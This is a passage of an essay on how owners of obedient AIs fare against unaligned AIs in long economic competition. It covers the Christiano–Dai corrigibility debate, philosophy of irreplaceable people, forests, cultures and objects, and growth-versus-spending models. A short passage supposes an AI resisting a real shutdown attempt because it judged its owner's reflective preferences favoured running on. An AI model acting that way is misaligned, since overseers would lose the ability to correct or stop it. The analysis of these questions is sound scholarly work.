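Simple goals may also make it easier to work together. Several unaligned AIs that can state their goals precisely might agree on an exact compromise and act as one efficient coalition. Humans who want flexible influence cannot easily do this, because they haven't decided how they will use that influence and don't know how their partners will use theirs. They may therefore fail to form the 99 equally efficient groups that the symmetry argument depends on.

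Christiano thinks adequate remedies exist. Partners could divide what they produce and bargain later about how to use it, hold a lottery for control of the whole, or let members vote to block certain uses. Dai was less sure, and cited Hanson's view that governance is hard. The damage cannot exceed the efficiency that a large coalition gains over small ones, but nobody has estimated that gain for coalitions of AIs.

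Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth for people to act as if it were. This conclusion depends on his judgement of how serious each failure is, and he leaves several of them open. He also points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful rather than copy what it does.

### Whether an obedient AI can plan as well as its rival

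AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Dai's main objection is that a corrigible AI which respects its user's mistakes or short-term wishes will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and plans for them directly. Human users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, and unaligned AIs would take advantage of those mistakes.

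Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions like telling the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, not telling it to start a car company because the user has heard car companies are profitable. An even better example would be telling it to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing about AI systems that learn much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a software bug without adding new ones. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes to show that the AI was safe and on broad ones to show that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were a step in training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of what was worth acquiring would reflect everything unaligned AIs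 knew about the subject.

He also explained that by short-term preferences he meant preferences on reflection, or roughly what the user would want after thinking the matter through under ideal conditions. Someone using a very capable AI may be unable to tell whether they are still in control. To satisfy their wish to stay in control, the AI therefore has to work out what they would count as control if they understood what was going on, rather than just make them feel in control.

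Christiano also argued that if the user expects other parties' resources to turn out more useful, an AI that understands this will see that the user would want it to act as those parties do. Dai replied with the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. A person may know that the opponent is getting into better positions, but this doesn't help them find better moves. They can only hand every decision to an AI of their own that aims directly at winning.

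For the owner who wants happy lives, handing over every decision seems acceptable. Her final share of resources measures what she wants about as well as winning measures success in chess, so her AI can aim at it directly. But she gives up some control. Dai noted that an AI acting on her preferences on reflection might resist a real attempt to shut it down if it concluded that those preferences favored keeping it running. Christiano accepted that designers may want AI to remain corrigible even when the user would on reflection prefer otherwise, to protect against mistakes. Such a rule could slow the AI down compared with a rival that has no off switch, though neither Dai nor Christiano estimated by how much.

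Christiano also says the AI should gather resources "without costs that the user would consider serious". For the owner who wants happy lives, that rules out extinction, great cruelty and perhaps a few other things. The owner who loves her neighbours and the forest behind her house would consider many more losses serious, and her AI would have to check every profitable move for them.

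## What ties a value to one person, ecosystem, culture or object

The owner loves her neighbours and the forest behind her house, and how much she must give up depends on which substitutes she would accept. If she would be just as happy with a new forest, planted after the competition to match the old one tree for tree, her AI can sell the land to the quarry, grow rich and replant. If she would regard the new forest as a fake, her AI has to keep the quarry out for as long as the competition lasts.

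An AI that wants to put off spending on something can try to store it so that it survives with little upkeep, or move it out of the way. It can also copy the thing while it still exists, or keep a record and re-create it after it has gone. The first two methods keep the original, but a copy or re-creation is a new thing, and people disagree about how much it is worth.

### Cohen's defence of what already exists

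In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of conservatism, which he describes as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, which Cohen calls particular value, or because of its special relation to her, which he calls personal value. He adds briefly that people should accept some things as given.

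Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate particular value with a story about Michelangelo. He has carved David from a uniquely rare material, and could destroy it and reuse the material for an even more beautiful Eve. Everyone agrees that Eve would be better. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should let him go ahead, but on Cohen's view we should keep David because it already exists. Their example of personal value is a wedding dress, which a bride may refuse to exchange for a finer one.

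The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses it as a condition:

replace x with y only if y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y are the values of the old and new things considered on their own, and Δ(x) is the extra weight the old thing gets because it exists. If the forest is worth 100 and the extra weight is 30, replacing it is justified only if the replacement is worth more than 130.

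Giving an existing thing a fixed amount of extra weight does little to protect it in a long competition. If clearing the forest now would let the AI plant a thousand equally good forests later, it would be trading 130 units of value for 100,000. An owner who adds up value this way should allow the clearing, though Cohen would want her to mourn the forest. The forest is safe only if she has no use for a thousand forests or would refuse any such trade, and refusing any such trade is a stronger position than Cohen's.

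Bader also points out that the replacement gets extra weight once it exists. Suppose the old forest is worth 130 to its owner and the new one would be worth 120, so she keeps the old one. If somebody replaces it anyway, she then has a forest worth 150 in place of one worth 130, and ought to be glad. An AI using this formula would therefore reach opposite answers depending on whether it judged the exchange before or after it happened.

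The formula gives even stranger results if existing bad things get an extra penalty, as symmetry suggests. Suppose the penalty is 5. An existing evil of −10 then counts as −15, so replacing it with a new evil of −14 looks like an improvement. Once the new evil exists, it counts as −19, and replacing it with one of −18 looks like an improvement too. An AI using this formula could keep making things worse while recording each swap as an improvement. Bader concludes that extra value is the wrong way to make things irreplaceable, and finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect.

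Philosophers also disagree about what makes the old thing special. Pugh and colleagues change the story so that Michelangelo has enough material left to carve Eve without touching David. As soon as he finishes, he thinks of something even better, but making it would mean destroying Eve. Replacing Eve seems much easier to accept than replacing David, and they think this is because nobody has a history with Eve yet. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly argues that someone who judges acts by their results can account for many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that Cohen's cases don't favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, though it constructs another case that does for anyone who shares his attitude. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified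 Attachment*, instead gives a psychological explanation, that people become attached to things that are part of their lives and are hurt when the attachment is broken.

These explanations lead to different plans for the owner's AI. If history is what counts, a replanted forest cannot replace the old one, because it lacks the old forest's past, but a ten-year-old plantation might be replaceable at little loss. If the pain of losing the forest is what counts, the AI has to protect it only while somebody is attached to it.

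### Whether the attachment is a mistake

Christiano wanted AI to act on what its owner would prefer after careful thought. If she would lose her attachment to a particular forest after thinking carefully, the AI could stop protecting it.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) collect evidence that people often favour whatever they happen to have. In one study, Californian electricity customers were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with a very reliable supply chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among those other customers, 58 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Most people in both groups preferred what they had, though probably neither group was emotionally attached to its tariff.

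Their test for this bias works on anything that can go up or down, such as human intelligence. They ask anyone who thinks raising it would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If both changes seem bad, the person must explain why the present level happens to be better than those on either side. Someone who can't explain this probably just prefers what is familiar.

The test gives a less damaging result when applied to the forest. The owner would object to exchanging it for either a better or a worse forest, but she can explain that either exchange would destroy the forest she cares about. Nebel (2015) makes this reply on Cohen's behalf in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. If we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may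 still be stronger, and he does not offer a new argument that Cohen is right.

In a stronger version of the test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe gene therapy would exactly cancel the effect. People should clearly take the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the poisoning. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this, so there was no special reason to keep the original level of intelligence.

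This version doesn't apply well to the forest, because a forest that is gone can't return the way intelligence can return to its old level. Suppose a storm destroys the forest and the owner plants a richer one. If she later turns down an offer to replace the new forest with a replica of the old one, this doesn't show that she never cared about the old one, because she was offered only a replica.

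Bostrom and Ord aim their test at judgements about what would be good overall, and accept that some personal attachments aren't errors. In another experiment they describe, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may simply have become fond of what they had. Nebel argues that someone who thinks all reasons come from a person's own preferences has no good ground for calling this irrational. An obedient AI can use the test to identify attachments worth asking the owner about, but she may keep them after thinking it over.

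### People

In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's animals and kill his children, and later gives him twice as many animals and ten new children. Nebel uses the story to show that replacements can't make up for every loss. The new animals more than make up for the ones Job lost, but the new children, though they may be just as lovable, don't make up at all for the ones who died.

One does not have to love anyone to reach this conclusion. On a person-affecting view of ethics, as Bostrom and Ord describe it, we should do the most good for people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, and there is no general reason to create extra people because their lives would be good. Someone who holds this view cannot let the present population die and make up for it later with a larger and happier one. The plan that works for the Eudaimonians would fail by her standards, even if every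 one of the dead was a stranger to her. (This differs from simply favouring people who live sooner, as Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, does when he argues that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save them.)

Philosophers of love have tried to explain why a perfect duplicate could not replace a loved one. In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), David Velleman argues that love responds to a value that every person has and that forbids trading one person for another. A duplicate of someone's daughter would have this value too, so the parent would have a second person to care about but would still have lost the first. Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) puts more weight on the shared past. A father who taught his daughter to swim does not share that past with a duplicate made last night, even if she remembers the lessons.

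Keeping the original person avoids these problems. If doctors could safely suspend the owner's mother and wake her after the competition, she would still be the same woman, and she might be easier to protect in the meantime. But her daughter would lose the years they could have spent together. The daughter can wait if she wants her mother to have a long and happy life at some point, but not if she wants to have lunch with her on Sundays, unless doctors suspend the daughter too.

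The best-developed methods of preserving brains fall short of suspension. In one, technicians pump a chemical fixative through the brain to lock its structure in place, then cool it to prevent decay for centuries. Supporters hope that a future machine could scan the connections between the cells and run the same mind on a computer. The fixative kills the cells, so the plan depends on re-creating the mind, even though the original brain is preserved. It also depends on the scan capturing everything that matters, and nobody has yet shown that a scan of a human brain can do this.

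Even if the scan works perfectly, whether the mother has survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intention, and on a broad version of his view, any cause of that continuity will do. The mother would then have everything that matters in survival, and her daughter could reasonably treat her as the same woman, with the same shared past. On the rival view that a person is a living human body, the mother died and somebody else now has her memories.

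*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* describes a case in which a nuclear missile is seconds from exploding and you can press a button that authorises a machine to build a perfect digital replica of you. Leaving aside the comfort it might give your family, would you have any reason to press it for your own sake? Someone who would not bother to press it should not want an AI to rely on copying to keep her alive.

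Cohen disliked even gradual replacement. He imagines a man replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls this "surely a ghastly scenario". Pugh and colleagues are not so sure that it is ghastly.

Some young children already doubt that a mind can be copied. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster and a machine that appeared to duplicate it. The children thought the machine had copied more of the hamster's physical features than its memories. According to Scientific American, about half of them believed that the two hamsters would not share memories, and about 70 per cent did when the experimenters introduced the original by name, as Dax. These children doubted that the machine could copy memories. They were not judging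 whether a hamster with all of Dax's memories would be Dax, which is the harder question for the owner's AI.

The owner can't decide for everyone she loves whether a copy would be the same person. She may think a copy of her mother would be her mother, while her mother thinks it would be a stranger. If the AI is supposed to give the mother what she wants, it has to plan for the mother's view too.

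### The living world

A forest is much harder to store than a painting. A seed bank can hold seeds from its plants, and a freezer can hold cells from its animals, but neither holds the soil, the fungi among the roots, or the particular slope and stream. If someone moved every tree to another valley, most people would say that the forest was gone and its trees were somewhere else.

The philosopher Robert Elliot considered a more ambitious promise in *Faking Nature* (1982). A mining company wants to dig up an area of natural beauty and says it will restore everything afterwards. Elliot grants for the sake of argument that the restoration will be perfect, but argues that the restored place would still lack part of the original's value, because natural processes made the original without human design. He compares the restored place to an expert forgery of a painting. He thinks a restored dune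 is better than a bare pit, but that the promise to restore it is a poor reason to let the company dig.

Elliot's argument depends on accepting that origin matters. *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life* addresses a related question about life as a whole. All known life has a common origin, so nobody has had to decide whether a second, manufactured kind would be worth as much, or would make the first seem less special. The paper suggests that people may care more about the variety among living things than about life having started only once. If so, a biosphere rebuilt with all its variety would keep much of what they value.

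The economist John Krutilla gave a warning similar to Elliot's, but his did not rely on origin. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), he argued that technology keeps making manufactured goods more plentiful but cannot produce more great natural wonders. As people grow richer, they will have more of every other kind of good and will probably value unspoilt places more. Krutilla also observed that some people are glad a wilderness exists even though they never intend to go there. If he is right, putting off the care of a forest does harm, because the forest will be gone by the time its owner is rich and wants it most. But his argument assumes a limit to technology, so an AI that could rebuild an entire ecosystem would answer his objection but not Elliot's.

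Economists' definitions of sustainability reflect a similar disagreement. Under weak sustainability, a generation may use up forests and fisheries if it leaves enough machines, knowledge and other wealth to make up for them. Under strong sustainability, it must keep natural resources themselves intact, or at least the ones that nothing else can replace. An AI that lets the forest be cleared and invests the proceeds could satisfy the weak rule without replanting any trees, but it would break the strong one.

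A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to say when re-creation has succeeded. Colossal Biosciences, an American company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read DNA from ancient remains, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and used the cells to make embryos that domestic dogs carried to birth. The company defended the name by saying that the animals look like dire wolves. The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor good substitutes for them. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, described them as grey wolves with 20 edits.

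Much of this dispute is about how closely the pups match dire wolves, since 20 edits leave millions of other differences between the two genomes. Better technology could settle that part. But even pups with a complete dire wolf genome would have no dire wolf parents to learn from, and much of the prey that dire wolves hunted is extinct. The existing pups may satisfy someone who wants large white wolves in the world, but not someone who wants the old line of descent to continue, because that line ended thousands of years ago and no genome can restore it.

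### Cultures

Nebel reads Cohen's principle as covering practices, traditions and institutions as well as objects, so it gives people a reason to save a culture even if an equally good one would replace it. But not every custom qualifies. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with every driver waking up used to the change. Many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left just because it is the current rule.

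Some traditions survive well as instructions. Nebel begins his paper with the Coca-Cola Company, which replaced its classic drink in 1985 with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings. Customers were furious, and the company brought the old formula back very successfully. Nebel doubts that the drink was valuable for its own sake, though he allows that some people may have seen it as part of their culture. The company could undo the loss for them because it still had the recipe.

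Most of a culture is hard to write down. For example, carpenters have rebuilt the main buildings of the great shrine at Ise in Japan about every twenty years for most of the past 1,300 years, using new timber on a neighbouring plot. Young carpenters learn the work from older ones who did it last time. If the rebuilding stopped for a century, drawings and films could guide a revival, but nobody alive would have learned the craft from someone who had practised it. The unbroken practice may therefore be irreplaceable, even though the particular buildings are not.

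A culture lasts only while people practice it, so it cannot be stored like a painting. A festival, for example, stops when nobody celebrates it. People can carry a culture to a new country, as many migrants have done, provided it does not depend on a particular mountain or river. They also keep changing it, so an AI that protected a village's way of life by preventing any change would destroy part of what the villagers valued.

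Hebrew is the most successful revival of a spoken language, and it gives some idea of how much of a language can be recovered from an archive. For well over a thousand years almost nobody spoke it as a mother tongue, and now millions do. But Jews kept praying, studying and writing in Hebrew throughout, so its revivers had far more to work with than a dictionary. Linguists still argue about how far modern Hebrew continues the ancient language and how far it is a new mixture shaped by the European languages its revivers grew up speaking.

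An owner who values the language, the stories and the songs could accept such a revival, and her AI could wait if it recorded enough beforehand. For an owner who values an unbroken chain of parents teaching children, one missing generation is a permanent loss. An owner may also care about the culture because her neighbours live by it, and then even an accurate revival among other people in a thousand years does nothing for them.

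### Objects and perfect copies

Objects are the easiest of the four to store. In *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017), the writer Alice Allan says that her toy puffin stays at her parents' house in England while she lives in Central Asia, and that it comforts her as much as ever when she visits. The puffin needs very little while she is away, as long as nobody loses it or throws it out.

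The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested copying in two studies, reported in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). They showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to make an exact copy of anything placed inside it. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an assistant behind a screen slipped in the replicas, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. *Cognitive Metaphysics* adds that the children watched the machine copy ordinary things, such as a block of wood or a rubber animal, before the experiment moved on to their own toys.

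In the first study, children were less willing to accept a copy of a toy they were attached to, such as one they slept with every night, than a copy of a toy they merely liked. By Allan's count, 4 of the 22 strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy their toy, 13 allowed it but turned down the copy, and only 5 were willing to take the copy home. The university says that a quarter refused to have the toy copied, which is slightly more than 4 in 22.

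The second study separated attachment from value by using objects the children had never owned. The experimenters showed six-year-olds a metal goblet and told them either that it was special because it was made of silver or that it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often thought the Queen's goblet was worth more than its copy. So they objected to a copy only when the original mattered because of who had owned it.

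Adults make similar distinctions, and culture affects them. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes perfect copies. Each person considered one object and rated the original and the copy by price, by how much they would like to own it, and by whether it belonged in a museum. Combining the three ratings gives these averages out of 100:

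| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| President Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The Americans valued the copy of the sweater about a third as much as the original. The Indian respondents valued it about four fifths as much, and the difference between original and copy was too small to be statistically reliable. The two groups agreed much more closely about the bone and the rock. Gjersoe and colleagues think the groups differed over the sweater because American culture places more weight on individuals, and therefore on things connected with them. They repeated the experiment with 609 people, replacing Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity. This time the Indian respondents valued the original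 sweater more than its copy, but the gap was again smaller than among the Americans.

These were ratings of imaginary objects, and a price partly reflects what someone expects other buyers to pay. Even so, most people gave the copy some value, which is evidence against the view that only the original matters. How much they gave it depended on the object and on who was judging. A copy's value also depends on what the object is for. If a museum wants a fossil to teach visitors about dinosaurs, a cast may be enough, since *Science museum educators’ views on object-based learning* finds it unclear whether originals affect learning differently from replicas.

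### When a copy is enough

| | What storage keeps | What a good copy or re-creation keeps | What decides whether that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | The same person, if someone can revive her, but not the missed years | Memories and character | Whether a person is her mind or her living body, and whether love depends on a shared past |
| **Ecosystems** | Seeds, cells and genes, but not the place | Species, scenery and ecological roles | Whether natural origin matters, and whether other wealth can make up for lost nature |
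| **Cultures** | Texts, recordings and tools, but not the living practice | The practice, after a break | Whether a culture is a set of ideas and skills or an unbroken tradition |
| **Objects** | The object itself | Its appearance and use | Whether its history is part of what people value |

If an owner accepts a copy in place of the original, her present-bound value becomes deferrable. Her AI only needs to record the original, keep the record safe and rebuild from it once the competition is over, using whatever resources it has by then. This puts her in nearly the same position as the owner who wants happy lives. Two owners who love the same forest could therefore face very different expansion taxes if only one of them agrees with Elliot.

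The AI must still make the record before the original is lost. It can't re-create species that nobody has catalogued or a craft that nobody has filmed, and it may not know in advance which details its owner will miss. Recording a whole forest well enough to rebuild it would take effort during the competition, though probably much less than guarding the forest for centuries.

Many owners will also be unsure what they think. Suppose the daughter gives even odds that a perfect copy of her mother would be her mother. Keeping her mother alive preserves her either way, while relying on the copy carries a 50 per cent chance of losing her for good. Better technology would not improve those odds, because she already assumes the copy is perfect. Unless she changes her mind about what makes someone the same person, her AI has to treat her mother as irreplaceable whenever it can.

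## How spending during growth reduces a party's final share

The daughter's AI has to spend money every year to keep her mother alive, and it cannot invest that money. A rival with nobody to look after can invest everything. How far the daughter falls behind in the long run depends mostly on whether her spending rises as she grows richer.

Suppose a party and its rival start with the same wealth, W₀, and earn the same yearly return, r, on whatever they invest. The rival spends nothing, so after t years it has W₀e^(rt). At r = 0.10 its wealth doubles about every seven years, and at r = 0.70 about once a year.

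### Spending a fixed share of wealth

If the daughter spends a constant fraction c of her wealth each year, her wealth grows at r − c instead of r, and after t years she has W₀e^((r − c)t). Dividing this by the rival's wealth gives

her wealth ÷ the rival's wealth = e^(−ct)

If c is 1 per cent a year, she has 0.37 times as much as the rival after 100 years and 0.007 times as much after 500.

These are ratios of wealth, whereas the expansion tax compares shares of the total. For someone who owns a small part of the world economy, the tax is one minus the ratio, or 63 per cent after a century. If she and the rival each start with half of the world economy, she ends the century with 27 per cent of it instead of 50, so the tax is 46 per cent. The figures below are for a small owner.

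The return r cancels out, so faster growth does not help her over a given number of years. It does help if the race ends when the rival's wealth reaches a given size, for example because nothing is left to claim. If the race ends when that wealth has grown a millionfold, it takes 138 years at r = 0.10, and she finishes with 25 per cent of the rival's wealth. At r = 0.70 it takes 20 years, and she finishes with 82 per cent.

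People spend like this when their standard for a good life for those they love rises with their income. American law also generally requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. If a foundation spends 5 per cent a year, its wealth halves relative to that of a non-spending rival every 14 years. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, thinks this minimum would be close to meaningless in a fully automated economy, because he expects returns many times higher than 5 per cent. The foundation would keep growing at those returns, but it would fall behind its rival just as fast as it would with lower returns. Even in the 20-year race, it would finish with only 37 per cent of the rival's wealth.

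### Spending a fixed amount

Now let the mother need a fixed amount C each year, however rich her daughter becomes. On the first day, the AI can divide the fortune into two pots. A pot of C/r earns exactly C a year, which pays the nurses for ever, and so it never grows. The other pot, W₀ − C/r, grows at the full rate because the AI takes nothing out of it. Adding the two gives

W(t) = (W₀ − C/r)e^(rt) + C/r

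(Solving the equation dW/dt = rW − C, which describes growth minus spending, gives the same result.)

Over time, the nurses' pot becomes a negligible part of her wealth, and the ratio of her wealth to the rival's approaches 1 − C/(rW₀), so her lasting loss is C/(rW₀). If she starts with W₀ = 100 and her mother needs C = 1 a year, the pot must hold 10 when r = 0.10, and she ends up 10 per cent behind the rival. When r = 0.70, the pot needs only about 1.4, and she ends up about 1.4 per cent behind.

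Early spending causes most of her loss, because that money would have grown the most. At r = 0.10, the first seven years of spending account for about half of the loss. A temporary need can therefore cost nearly as much as a permanent one. Thirty years of nursing would cost her 9.5 per cent of her final wealth, compared with 10 per cent for nursing that never ended.

All this holds only if C is less than rW₀, so that the first year's nursing costs less than her wealth grows that year. If the two are equal, her wealth never changes while the rival's keeps growing. If nursing costs more, she runs out of money. A daughter who starts with 5 instead of 100 would be bankrupt in seven years at r = 0.10. At r = 0.70 she could keep paying, but she would lose 29 per cent.

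Many costs are neither fixed nor proportional to wealth. If the yearly cost starts at C and rises at rate g, where g is less than r, the owner has to set aside more money on the first day, and the lasting loss becomes C/((r − g)W₀). The table compares kinds of spending for an owner who starts with 100.

| Spending during the race | Loss at r = 0.10 | Loss at r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 0% | 0% |
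| 1 a year, for ever | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1 a year at first, rising by 5% a year | 20% | 1.5% |
| 1% of wealth a year, after 100 years | 63% | 63% |
| 1% of wealth a year, after 500 years | 99.3% | 99.3% |

If the cost rises as fast as the rival's wealth, no pot is large enough, and the owner's 100 runs out after a century.

Spending on a present-bound value therefore reduces a rich owner's final share fairly little if the value is satiable, and the reduction is smaller when growth is faster. If she instead spends more on the value as she grows richer, her share keeps shrinking for as long as growth lasts. Someone who wants happy lives, no matter when they occur, can wait until growth ends to spend, as in the first row.

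### Deadlines

She can choose the first row only if what she values will still exist, or can still come into existence, at the end. People die, species go extinct and languages lose their last speakers. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of the Alaskan language Eyak, died in 2008, so money made since then cannot pay for a conversation with her.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, shows that such deadlines matter little to a utilitarian. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Yet he thinks a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so 10 million years is less than 1 per cent of the time available.

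Bostrom writes that for someone who cares only about existing people, "it is crucial that extant people be saved". Such a person has a reason to want technology to advance quickly, but has to weigh it against the risk that moving too fast kills everyone.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, attaches numbers to this balance. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left. If superintelligent AI kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. When the only choice is between launching such an AI now and never launching it, a launch that has a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

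(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

Waiting may also make the launch safer. When Bostrom accounts for this, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. His basic figures assume that about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. Reducing a low initial risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of only about five months, whereas the utilitarian would wait 10 million years for the same improvement.

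These calculations leave out a lot. Caring less about distant years, as many people do, usually lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's model. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Someone replied that concern for children does favour waiting longer, but concern for parents favours a shorter wait. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The figures show how much someone whose values depend on ageing people can lose by waiting, but they don't establish when anyone should build superintelligent AI.

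Medicine could greatly reduce the loss from delaying spending on people alive today. Cutting the annual death rate from one in 40 to one in 1,400 would raise the share of them who survive a century's wait from about 8 per cent to about 93 per cent. An owner who cares about her neighbours may therefore do best to spend heavily on medicine early and then let her AI invest nearly everything.

A village or a family can outlast all its present members, so someone who cares about it can be more patient than someone who cares about one neighbour. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives discount rates for people who discount the future only because they may not live to see it. A purely selfish person discounts it at roughly m + M, where m is the yearly risk of one's own death and M is the yearly risk of human extinction. A family that replaces every death with a birth need only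 discount at M, because births protect the family line against individual deaths but not against human extinction. The paper cites an estimate that more than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived have died out.

An AI can reduce the cost of meeting a deadline by paying as late as possible. If recording a language costs 10 units, an owner who starts with 100 and pays on the first day loses 10 per cent of their final wealth. Paying after 20 years, with wealth growing at r = 0.10, takes only 1.4 per cent, but the last fluent speaker may die before then. Each year's delay saves about 1 unit at first, so an owner who would give up 50 units to save the language should pay once the yearly risk of losing it exceeds about 2 per cent. An owner who would not give up the language for any sum should pay immediately.

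### Which savers end up with the capital

For nearly a century, economists have studied a similar contest in which people spend early because of impatience rather than sick relatives. At the end of a 1928 paper on saving, the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society in which some people are more patient than others would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) describes how later economists tested this idea and proves a strong version of it.

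Robert Becker showed in 1980 that if households cannot borrow, the economy has only one possible steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. This happens because people keep saving until the return on capital falls to the most patient household's discount rate. If that household discounts the future at 2 per cent a year and the others at 3, the return settles at 2 per cent. The patient household is willing to keep its capital at that return, but the others would need at least 3 per cent, so they spend theirs. Truman Bewley found in 1982 that if people can borrow against their future wages, all but the most patient eventually consume nothing.

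Becker's result does not prove that an economy will ever reach the steady state. Mitra and Sorger prove that if people adjust their saving continuously, as Ramsey assumed, the economy will reach it and the most patient household will own everything after a finite time. Economists have constructed exceptions in which people instead make decisions once per period. Some of these economies cycle for ever or behave chaotically, and in one, even the most patient household keeps running out of capital.

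Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient people can sometimes hold on to some capital if people without any wealth keep entering the economy. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can produce this result where it would not otherwise occur.

In Becker's economy, the impatient can live on their wages. Trammell argues that full automation would remove this protection. In the past, when the rich accumulated more machines, the machines needed workers, so returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can do all the work, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and a family that spends its fortune cannot earn another. Without wages, the daughter must pay for everything, including nurses, out of her returns.

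Patience does not always win, because a patient investor may make bad bets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, consider markets in which people can trade claims on every possible event. They show that when these markets work efficiently, who survives in the long run depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in an index:

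survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to next year relative to this year, such as 0.99. The error is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the trader's probabilities and the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

In their simplest example, each trader consumes a fixed share of wealth and bets the rest on what will happen next, so it is like the first case above with gambling added. A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time has an error of about 0.02, which slows the growth of the trader's wealth as much as reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.97. A value-stable AI willing to wait a thousand years could therefore lose to a less patient AI that forecasts better. If everyone has access to equally good AI advice, as Trammell expects for people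 with the same budget, patience will matter more.

The index assumes that the economy does not keep growing. If it does, Blume and Easley find that it also matters how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Two owners, for example, might both discount the future at 1 per cent a year and earn 10 per cent on their investments. For the first, doubling her consumption halves the benefit of one more unit, and she does best by spending 1 per cent of her wealth a year. For the second, doubling her consumption cuts that benefit to an eighth. She expects to be so rich later that extra money will hardly matter to her, so she spends 7 per cent a year. After a century she has a quarter of 1 per cent of the first owner's wealth, even though they are equally patient.

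In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell reaches the same conclusion, that people who never tire of having more will save more and end up with most of the wealth.

The earlier result that satiable values reduce a party's final share only slightly depends on the party investing the money left over. In the fixed-cost case, the daughter's AI invested everything her mother did not need. If the daughter wants only her mother's comfort, she has little reason to invest more than a reserve, so her share will shrink. If she also wants to fill distant galaxies with happy lives, she has strong reason to invest the rest, and paying for her mother's care only slightly reduces the number of galaxies she can fill.

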